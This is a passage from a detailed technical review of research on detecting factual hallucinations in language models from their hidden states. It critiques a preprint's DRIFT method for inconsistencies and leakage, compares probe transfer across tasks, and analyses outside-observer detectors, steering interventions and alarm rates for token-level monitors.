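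Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared DRIFT with a version that joins the averaged states end to end without subtracting them. They also tested SAPLMA, the last-token classifier that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. The average AUROCs over the twelve models were:

| What the probe reads | HaluBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between layers (DRIFT) | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| The same kind of states, joined without subtraction | 0.883 | 0.718 |
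| Last token's state at one layer (SAPLMA) | 0.879 | 0.706 |

On TruthfulQA, the joined states beat the differences in all twelve models. The largest gap, 14.6 points for Qwen3-32B, may be unreliable because Hussain and Kantarcioglu had to extract that model's states again for DRIFT after a numerical failure. Without that model, the joined states still lead by 4.0 points on average. This lead is more impressive because the joined version used only three of the four layers, according to the description of the method.

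Subtraction between layers can lose information for the same reason as subtraction between tokens. A truth coordinate with the same value at all four layers cancels out of every difference, so DRIFT can't use it, but a probe on the states can.

This comparison uses changes between layers, averaged over a whole answer, so it doesn't test changes between tokens. But it shows that a method built on changes can score well even when the changes add nothing to the states. A reader who saw only DRIFT's score of 0.879 on HaluBench might wrongly credit the changes.

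### The change from before an answer to after it

One of the other methods in the preprint comes closer to the hypothesis. It has the label Approach F, and its input is

$$x = \big[\,h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}},\ \cos(h_{\text{before}},h_{\text{after}}),\ \lVert h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}}\rVert\,\big]$$

Here the two states come from just before and just after "the answer token", and a linear classifier again makes the prediction. If the answer is a single token, the difference between the states is a token transition. But most answers in these datasets are longer, and if the states lie on either side of a whole answer, their difference covers all the tokens in between and can't show where an error began.

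For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Approach F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| RAGTruth | not available | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu warn that the perfect scores are artifacts. When the prompt already contains the answers, the state "before" the answer encodes their text, so the classifier can learn from this leaked text.

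The results on TruthfulQA, where the leak is considered weakest, do not support the hypothesis. There, Approach F scored 9 points below SAPLMA, which uses a single state, and slightly below the text control. On RAGTruth, Approach F scored 0.57, which is close to chance.

The 0.97 on HaluBench is the best result for anything like a token transition, about 5 points above SAPLMA. But the state before the answer also contains the question and any source document. A classifier could use that state to identify the kind of question, and some kinds may have far more false answers than others. Approach F also seems to use several layers, while SAPLMA uses one. The preprint doesn't report results for a probe given only the state before the answer or for one given only the state after it, which together would settle much of this.

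### What the live-generated datasets contain

The preprint's conclusions rest mainly on HaluBench and RAGTruth, but the models under study probably didn't write the answers in either dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list HaluBench with exactly 250 answers that passed the check and 250 that failed. Twelve models writing their own answers would be unlikely to all produce that split, so the labels seem to belong to a fixed set of answers that every model read. RAGTruth's annotators likewise marked the answers of older models, such as Llama-2. Only the second HaluEval run clearly counts as live generation in the stricter sense, where the model under study produced the text itself.

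HaluBench also overlaps with the other datasets. *Token-Guard* (2026), a paper about decoding, lists HaluEval and RAGTruth among HaluBench's sources, along with questions about finance, medicine and sport. This overlap could explain why the text control still reached 0.77 on HaluBench. Because HaluBench combines several sources, a probe could also plausibly learn that answers from one source are more often false and use the source as a clue.

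The best single method also reached its full score on HaluBench after training on only 20 examples. To be found from so few examples among tens of thousands of features, the difference it learned must be large. That difference may be in truthfulness, but a difference in source or format would be at least as easy to learn.

On RAGTruth, nearly every method was close to chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report setting aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, or about 100 answers for RAGTruth, 31 in one class and 69 in the other. With so few answers, a detector that guessed at random would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. The confidence intervals published for other datasets are too narrow to come from a fifth of the data, so the researchers may have used cross-validation to score every answer. The range for RAGTruth would then be 0.45 to 0.55, but a weak signal could still go unnoticed.

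The result still agrees with *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, whose linear probes on single hidden states also performed close to chance on RAGTruth. Most of a long answer may agree with its source document, so averaging over all tokens can easily hide one wrong date.

### Contradictions in the preprint

Several of the preprint's statements conflict with its own numbers:

| Statement | Conflicting result |
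|---|---|
| All 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth | One method scores 0.78 and another 0.39 |
| The text control scores about 0.50 on the live-generated datasets | It scores 0.77 on HaluBench and has no score on RAGTruth |
| Approach F doesn't apply to live-generated data | It has scores on both such datasets |
| TruthfulQA is teacher-forced | An appendix calls it live-generated |
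| DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu | The table of verification checks gives 0.89 |
| A score within 0.05 of the text control marks a possible artifact | DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval counts as the best "artifact-free" result, although the control scores 0.98 |

The 0.78 matters most, because it would contradict the claim that no detector works on RAGTruth. The method behind it generates ten answers to a prompt, measures how much each number in the hidden state varies between them, and trains a linear probe on those variances. The same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to models repeating popular myths confidently, which gives false answers low variance. That would explain a reversed score for an untrained measure of variance, but a probe trained on TruthfulQA's labels should have learned that low variance goes with false answers. The published numbers may therefore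 come from a different procedure than the one described, so it isn't safe to rely on the 0.78 or to ignore it.

One check meant to catch artifacts can't detect them. It shuffles the test labels 30 times, keeps the trained probe's scores fixed, and confirms that the average AUROC is near 0.5. Shuffled labels give an average near 0.5 whatever the probe has learned, even if it has learned only the wording.

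Some of the low scores for older methods also depend on how Hussain and Kantarcioglu rebuilt them. They reduce HALLUSHIFT to one untrained number, the cosine distance between the states at 60% and 85% of the model's depth. The original by Dasgupta and colleagues trains a classifier on many such distances and on output probabilities. On TruthfulQA, its cosine features alone scored 0.81 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.43 for the single cosine distance with Llama-3.3-70B.

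The reduced version scored 0.31 on HaluBench, which the preprint describes as near chance. Reversing its sign would give 0.69, so even the one number it uses carries some signal, and a trained classifier would have learned the right sign. The retest also left out the trivia questions on which HALLUSHIFT had its suspicious score of 0.992. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original result.

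No corrected version or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. The comparison between layer differences and joined states is probably the preprint's most reliable result for the drift hypothesis, because it uses the same models and datasets for both and the joined states scored higher on TruthfulQA every time. The ranking of older methods needs independent replication.

### Truth directions that differ between tasks

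A detector of factual drift has to work on topics it was not trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the others. The probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, which contains HaluEval questions. All other combinations of training and test datasets scored between 0.31 and 0.60.

These figures also have problems. Even when training and test data came from the same dataset, DRIFT scored only 0.64 on HaluEval and 0.80 on HaluBench, well below the main results. The probes trained on TruthfulQA and HaluBench had almost identical scores on four of the six test sets, which is odd for probes with different training data.

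Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied the same question more carefully in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference. Azizian and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each dataset, using the hidden state at or just before the token that ends the answer.

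Probes transferred well between similar sets of factual questions but did much worse in most other combinations. Probes for biology and mathematics were largely useless elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues also found weak transfer, but *Truth as a Trajectory* reported gains on unfamiliar benchmarks.

To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues measured the angles between the probes' directions. The cosine was above 0.7 between the probes for two sets of trivia questions and below 0.5 for most pairs. They describe most pairs as nearly orthogonal, which uses the term loosely, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. These hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Many of the probes may therefore share something, though not enough to transfer well.

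A small cosine is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two probes with orthogonal directions can make the same predictions. This can happen when two coordinates of the hidden state always rise and fall together and each probe puts all its weight on a different one. The same problem affects another test, in which Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few coordinates and found little overlap between tasks. Across pairs of tasks, the cosine explained about 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred.

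More direct tests support their conclusion. A probe trained on six tasks wasn't reliable on the seventh. They also couldn't recover a good direction for the seventh task by combining the directions for the other six, even with the best possible weights. A larger detector with 16 small networks, which learned to send each input to the most suitable ones, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data.

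*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models. Cosines between the directions for correct answers to science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA mostly ranged from −0.17 to 0.17, and none exceeded 0.31.

A probe trained on token transitions in one topic can fail on another. Suppose a false step changes the state by (−1, 0) in a text about films and by (0, −1) in a text about biology. A probe trained on films uses only the first coordinate, so it gives the false step in biology a score of 0. Subtracting neighbouring states removes a constant offset between the two topics, but the directions of the false steps would still differ. Azizian and colleagues didn't probe transitions, so transitions might still generalise better than states.

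A detector can also fail on a new task because its threshold is wrong. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. With the usual threshold, the probes accepted an average of 34% on unfamiliar tasks, but 69% or more in a fifth of the tests. They then tried conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits this error. The most cautious version accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but only 24% of right ones.

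According to Azizian and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe SAPLMA on true and false sentences about several subjects and found that it worked on a new subject. Levinstein and Herrmann later added negations to such sentences, and accuracy fell by roughly 20%. The sentences about the new subject were of the same kind as the training sentences, so a probe could succeed on them without having learned a general sign of truth.

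Dasgupta and colleagues report an exception. HALLUSHIFT scored 0.884 on a set of reading comprehension questions after training on TruthfulQA, and 0.876 after training on the reading questions. In both cases the labels came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely an answer matches a reference. If the classifier partly learned to recognise answers that get low BLEURT scores, that ability would also transfer between the datasets.

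### Traces of wording at every depth

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found no layer where the influence of wording had disappeared. Choosing a layer where the model has turned individual words into meaning might still reduce that influence, but may not remove it.

Their test uses three sentences. In the case of the Ford biography they could be:

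- Original (a): "Harrison Ford was born in 1942."
- Paraphrase (p): "The year of Harrison Ford's birth is 1942."
- Distractor (d): "Harrison Ford was born in 1943."

The test turns each sentence into one vector, either the last token's state or the average over all tokens, and calculates the distances D between them. A layer passes if the two sentences with the same meaning are the closest pair:

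$$D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,d),\ D(p,d)\}$$

Rizwan and colleagues ran this test on several open models with CounterFact and with a harder set of descriptions that change an object, a property or a relation. Errors due to shared words occurred at every depth, but were most common around the middle and became rarer in later layers. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the later layers. Models trained to judge similarity of meaning had almost no trouble with CounterFact, but still struggled when only a property or a relation changed.

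They also trained linear probes to identify the current token from its hidden state. The probes' accuracy was high in early layers and lowest around the middle, then rose again before falling near the end. The middle layers may not be ideal for a drift detector, even though the token's identity is hardest to read there, because sentences with shared words were most often too close together in those layers and the models' performance on many tests of meaning dipped there too.

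These results don't rule out a truth direction, because a distance combines thousands of coordinates, while a probe can pick out the few that matter, as Obeso and colleagues' probe did when it separated true names from false ones. But the results show that moving to a deeper layer isn't enough to remove the effect of wording from a test of token transitions. A better method is to use the same tokens in true and false statements, such as "1943" in a false sentence about Ford and in a true one about the battle of Kursk.

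### Controls for a convincing test

The labels and the questions can mislead as much as the hidden states. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if it has a low ROUGE score, which measures how many words it shares with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgements and found its precision extremely low. Some established detectors performed up to 45.9% worse when the labels came from measures closer to human judgement. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that detectors also exploit clues in the question, which helps on familiar benchmarks but not outside them.

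A ready-made dataset is unlikely to solve all these problems. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, drew up a list of properties that a benchmark for hallucination detection should have and found no existing one with all of them. For the narrower hypothesis about token transitions, a convincing test would need these controls:

1. The model under study writes the text, and the detector reads the states from that same run. The prompt contains no answer key and no rejected answer.
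2. People check the labels and mark the onset token. A rule chosen in advance decides which fragment of a false name or year counts as the onset.
3. Each onset has a matching true token of the same kind, at a similar position and after another true token.
4. Each question has several answers, some right and some wrong, and the main score compares answers to the same question. A detector that reads only the question shows how much its difficulty reveals.
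5. One rival detector receives only the words, and another receives the hidden states of a different language model that reads the same text. If either does as well as the main detector, the signal doesn't depend on the model that made the error.
6. The main comparison is the ablation proposed earlier, in which detectors of equal size differ only in whether they receive the previous token's state, a stand-in for it or the difference itself.
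7. No detector uses later tokens or any feature that depends on the finished answer.
8. Training and test data differ in topic, task and phrasing, and the test includes negated sentences. The alarm threshold comes from the training tasks alone.
9. The researchers choose the layer, the measure and its expected direction before they see the test results. They also shuffle the training labels and retrain the whole detector, which shows what score the procedure produces without any real signal.
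10. Older methods run in their original form and first reproduce a published score.
11. The test contains enough onsets. With 100 onsets and 100 matched true tokens, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.75 is about ±0.07, which could hide most of the gains that subtraction or word order has produced so far. With 1,000 of each, it is about ±0.02.

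## What the findings say about model internals

Suppose a detector passes all of these controls and still finds false statements from hidden states. Its score alone would not show what it has found in them. There are at least four readings, and each predicts something that the others don't:

| Reading | What the detector responds to | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the statement is true | It separates confident errors from confident correct answers |
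| Uncertainty | Whether the model had a firm answer | A lucky guess scores like an unlucky one |
| Typicality | How much the text resembles the training data | A true statement in odd wording scores as less true |
| Wording | The words, which hidden states also carry | A reader of the text alone does equally well |

Hidden states cannot reflect a fact that the model never learned in training, which limits how far they can track truth. The fairest test of whether they do uses errors on facts the model has learned, such as when it answers one wording of a question correctly but gives a confident wrong answer to another.

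### Confident errors and odd wording

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues provide cases that separate truth from uncertainty. They had models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. "Chicago" is an example, since Obama has strong links to the city but was born in Honolulu. The other wrong answers were unassociated, such as a random city for a person the model has no information about.

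For Llama-3-8B, the AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers were:

| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| State at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which can be collected without access to the model, detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states do. Most of the signal therefore seems to reflect whether the model has anything to recall about the subject, which favours the uncertainty reading.

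The 0.69 is harder to interpret. It shows that the states contain information that the answer's probability doesn't. That information could be about whether the answer is true, but it could also be about the kind of question, if questions about birthplaces produce more associated errors than others do. The probe also appears to read the end of the prompt, before the answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself, so this test may underestimate what the states contain.

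Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how the typicality of a statement's wording affects probes that separate true statements from false ones. They altered statements with typing errors, unusual word order, negation or translation, and trained new probes on each version. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less predictable to the model. On a set of exam questions, AUROC fell even for those the model answered correctly in their normal form.

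So the separation between true and false statements depends on familiar wording. But because Haller and colleagues retrained the probes each time, their results don't show whether a probe trained on normal text would classify an oddly worded truth as false. Typing errors may also make sentences harder for the model to interpret. A sharper test would use one fixed probe to compare a familiar falsehood with an oddly worded truth. If the falsehood scored higher for truth, the probe would be responding more to typicality than to truth.

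### When another model can find the errors

A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text so far. If the same model processes its finished answer again, it computes the same states, apart from rounding, so the states contain no extra information from when it wrote the answer. A claim that the signal is the generator's private knowledge can therefore only mean that the signal depends on that model's weights, for example on whether they store Ford's birth date. Running a different model on the same text tests this claim.

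Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, ran this test token by token. They tagged each token as safe, as the onset of a hallucinated span or as its continuation, so a false span of five tokens has one onset tag and four continuation tags. The texts were answers to questions, with test sets for three models:

| Model | Tokens | Onsets | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
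| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 10,985 | 265 | 2,923 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 32,017 | 707 | 18,288 |
| Mistral-7B, on RAGTruth | 11,914 | 57 | 616 |

For each token, the detector receives activations from five attention blocks and five feed-forward blocks. Gupta and Buscaldi chose the blocks where the average activations for true and hallucinated text differed most in direction. In a later test, ten randomly chosen blocks worked about as well, so the original ten are probably not special sites of hallucination.

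The simplest detector is a small network (an MLP) that reads one token at a time. Others add a BiLSTM, a recurrent network much like the BiGRU, sometimes with an attention layer. Some also use a conditional random field (CRF), which scores whole sequences of tags and discourages impossible ones, such as a continuation without an onset. The largest passes the activations through BERT, a pretrained text model, before the CRF. On SmolLM2's answers, adding a CRF to the BiLSTM raised the precision of onset tags from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24, so the detector made fewer false alarms but missed more onsets.

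The researchers then had other models read the same answers and trained detectors on those models' states. They scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.024 on SmolLM2's answers, which is the share of tokens that are onsets. A detector trained on the states of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.471 on those answers. Detectors trained on SmolLM2's own states scored 0.330 with the MLP and 0.362 with BERT.

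Gemma 2 may simply be the more capable model, so Gupta and Buscaldi also had the small SmolLM2 read the answers of the larger Mistral:

| Detector | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM and CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM, attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT and CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Guessing | 0.005 | 0.005 |

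These differences mean little because there are only 57 onsets. Going by the published recall, the detector in the fourth row found 12 onsets from Mistral's states and 11 from SmolLM2's. A recall of 12 in 57 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Gupta and Buscaldi also acknowledge that all the results come from a single training run.

SmolLM2 led only when the detector used a CRF, and the procedure for those detectors also differed. In every test with an outside reader, the researchers scaled up the scores of rare onset tags before choosing the final sequence. They did not do this when the input was Mistral's own states, which could account for SmolLM2's lead. The evidence supports the claim that an outside reader does about as well as Mistral's own states, but not that it does better.

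Even if SmolLM2's states only match Mistral's own at locating Mistral's errors, the case for private knowledge is weaker. SmolLM2 has no access to what Mistral has memorised, so the text and what SmolLM2 has learned would be enough to explain the score. Consistent with this, Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, as expected if success depends on how much the model reading the text knows.

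A tie doesn't rule out private knowledge, because two detectors with the same score may catch different errors. A direct test would be to train one detector on the states of both models. If Mistral's states improved detection more than those of an equally capable third model, they would contain something specific to Mistral.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) applied a linear probe to an observer, a Gemma-2 model that had not written the text being tested. The observer processes a source text followed by a continuation, and the probe uses its internal state at the final full stop. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 on one set of news summaries and 0.97 on another, but only 0.75 on short stories whose endings contradict earlier details, such as one in which a bald character goes for a haircut.

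The news scores are probably higher than the probe would get in ordinary use. GPT-4.1 wrote the false sentences under instructions to invent a detail and the true ones under instructions to stay close to the article, and these instructions may have produced different styles. The stories are a better test of contradiction, and simple measures of word overlap did worse than the probe on them (0.66).

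### Evidence for a small private signal

Outside models can predict whether a model will answer correctly, perhaps partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own states at the end of the question or another model's. On the full test sets, the other model's states mostly worked as well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's correctness was also a good predictor of the other's.

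On the factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states did better. In a four-model version of the test, a model's own states led in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. They had no advantage in mathematics.

The factual advantage is probably inflated. Another model's states partly indicate whether that model will be right, but exactly one of the two models is right on each of these questions, so this signal leads to the wrong prediction. The test still suggests that some information is specific to each model, but it only covers risk before the answer begins, so it can't show whether a model's states contain private information about an onset.

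*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests the wording interpretation by comparing hidden states with text-only classifiers, using models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Across different questions, the hidden states from early in an answer scored 0.118 higher in AUROC than a word-frequency classifier, but a fine-tuned language model given only the text did about as well as the hidden states. Between two answers to the same question, surface features scored 0.515, close to chance, and the hidden states added 0.243. This is evidence against the simplest version of the wording interpretation, though a stronger text-only model might close some of the gap.

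### True, false and neither

All four readings so far assume that a detector sorts statements into two classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third label, "neither", for statements that a model has no basis to judge. They wrote such statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested 16 models. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labeled these statements true or false, even with a procedure that let them abstain.

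For factual drift, the third label distinguishes a false birth year from an invented person. The model may have learned the correct birth year, but it has learned nothing about the invented person. A detector trained with two labels may respond only to the invented person.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false ones from everything else. The two directions were not opposites, and they conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood along a single axis. But the third class could produce this result by itself. Suppose the average states are:

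- true statements at (1, 0)
- false statements at (−1, 0)
- statements with invented names at (0, 1.73)

Here, only the first axis distinguishes true statements from false ones, and the second indicates invented names. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each class gives a direction of (1.5, −0.87) for true statements and (−1.5, −0.87) for false ones. The cosine between these directions is −0.5, but it would be −1 if they were opposites.

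The paper also reports the effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 if they lie on one line and 2 if they are at right angles. On the usual definition, the example above gives 1.93, the same as the average for the paper's main probe. The measured angle is therefore compatible with a single truth axis plus a separate familiarity axis. The practical warning about two-label probes doesn't depend on this geometry.

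### Readable information and used information

A property is readable if a probe can predict it from a hidden state, and used if the model's later computation depends on it. A hidden state could contain a readable trace of falsehood that has no effect on what the model writes next, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the trace. An intervention that changes the property and little else can show whether it does.

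O'Neill and colleagues added their direction to the state of Gemma-2-2B once, at the start of a news summary. When they pushed hardest towards hallucination, GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of the summaries contained one. When they pushed hardest the other way, the figure was 35%, but 84% of the summaries were repetitive, which leaves little room for invented details. The probe also gave its lowest hallucination scores to repetitive text from unrelated sources. The direction clearly affects the output, but it may reflect how repetitive the text is more than whether it is true.

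Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included a control for such general effects. They moved the state just before the answer along a proposed truth direction, then against it, and recorded how the log-probability of the correct answer changed. They did the same for a random answer of equal length. If Δ is the change, c the correct answer and r the random one, the specific effect is

$$\beta = (\Delta_c^{+}-\Delta_c^{-})-(\Delta_r^{+}-\Delta_r^{-})$$

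Suppose the push along the direction raises "Latvia" by 0.5 and a random word by 0.2, while the opposite push lowers them by 0.6 and 0.3. The difference between the two pushes is then 1.1 for "Latvia" and 0.5 for the random word, so β = 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The measured effect, in standardised units, was 0.44 for the paper's main probe and 0.16 for the plain difference between average true and false states. Another older probe, TTPD, reached 0.41 although it classified statements as true or false much less reliably on new topics, so a direction can influence answers without being a good detector of truth.

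A random word is too easy a control, though, because a direction that made every country name more likely would pass the test even if it had nothing to do with truth. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would be much more informative.

For factual drift, the intervention should act after the model has read the error. Take two runs that differ only in Ford's birth year, and let u be the proposed truth direction, with length 1. Replace the false run's state at the year with

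$$h' = h_F + [(h_T-h_F)\cdot u]\,u$$

This gives the false run the same reading along u as the true run and leaves every other direction unchanged. If the model uses that reading, its continuation should move towards what it would have written after the true year, for instance by becoming less likely to correct the date. Changes of the same size in random directions should not have this effect, and a change along the direction that separates "1942" from "1943" as words should not have it either. A researcher could find that direction from sentences where 1943 is correct.

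People would then need to check the new text for accuracy, fluency and repetition. Even if none of these changed, the model might still use the information, because copies could exist at other layers or tokens.

### Truth as a direction or as a path

If truth is a fixed direction, a detector needs only the current state's reading along it. If truth is a path, the detector also needs to know how the state got there. The two pictures often agree at an onset, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose one detector flags any reading below 0, and another flags any fall of at least 2 from one token to the next:

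| Current token | Previous reading | Current reading | Direction detector | Path detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First false token after true text | +1 | −1 | Flags it | Flags it |
| Later token in the same false passage | −1 | −1 | Flags it | Doesn't flag it |
| Obscure true name after a famous one | +3 | +1 | Doesn't flag it | Flags it |

Only the last two cases distinguish between the accounts, so a test that scores only first errors after true text can't tell them apart, however many error onsets it includes.

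The limited evidence favours a direction in a single token's representation over a pattern of changes between tokens. On SmolLM2's answers, Gupta and Buscaldi's one-token detector ranked onsets with an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.895 for their BERT version, which used the whole sequence. With the random blocks, the one-token detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.380, compared with 0.252 to 0.313 for the three recurrent versions.

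This comparison is somewhat biased against the view that drift shows in token-to-token changes. The recurrent detectors received only 64 numbers per token, produced by a network trained to classify single tokens, so they may have lacked information about those changes. A single state can also contain some information about earlier changes, because attention draws on previous tokens.

Both kinds of detector are subject to the reversals during role play and transfer weakly between tasks, so both would need a way to adapt to the context.

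### Locating errors and raising alarms

The Mistral test set has one onset for every 209 tokens. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the onsets and wrongly flags 10% of all other tokens:

- Onsets caught: 0.7 × 57 ≈ 40
- False alarms: 0.1 × 11,857 ≈ 1,186
- Share of alarms that are correct: 40 / (40 + 1,186) ≈ 3.3%

For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.34% of the other tokens. On Mistral's own states, the BiLSTM with attention and a CRF stayed below that rate, with about 17 false alarms (0.14%), but it missed 45 of the 57 onsets.

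Even a false-alarm rate of 0.14% per token is a problem if a single alarm stops the answer. If false alarms were independent, about half of all error-free 500-token answers would trigger at least one.

A monitor can improve these odds by checking only names, dates and numbers, where errors are more common. In the earlier example with Obeso and colleagues' detector, about half of the alarms were correct. If a monitor only has to mark suspicious passages, its alarms can also come a few tokens late, since a flag on the second token of a false name still helps a reader.

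Obeso and colleagues tested a monitor on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stopping an answer whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the remaining answers were more accurate, but when hallucinations fell meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too.

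If a separate model works as well as the generator's own states for detecting drift, it can also serve as a monitor. It needs its own pass over the text, but it can check a commercial system whose states are not public, and it can be larger than the model it checks.

Confident errors remain hard to detect with either arrangement. For the most popular subjects, Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations, which probes detect poorly, made up 14% of Llama-3-8B's answers and unassociated ones 34%, so about three in ten errors were associated. A second model may have learned the same misleading association, in which case the monitor would have to look the fact up.
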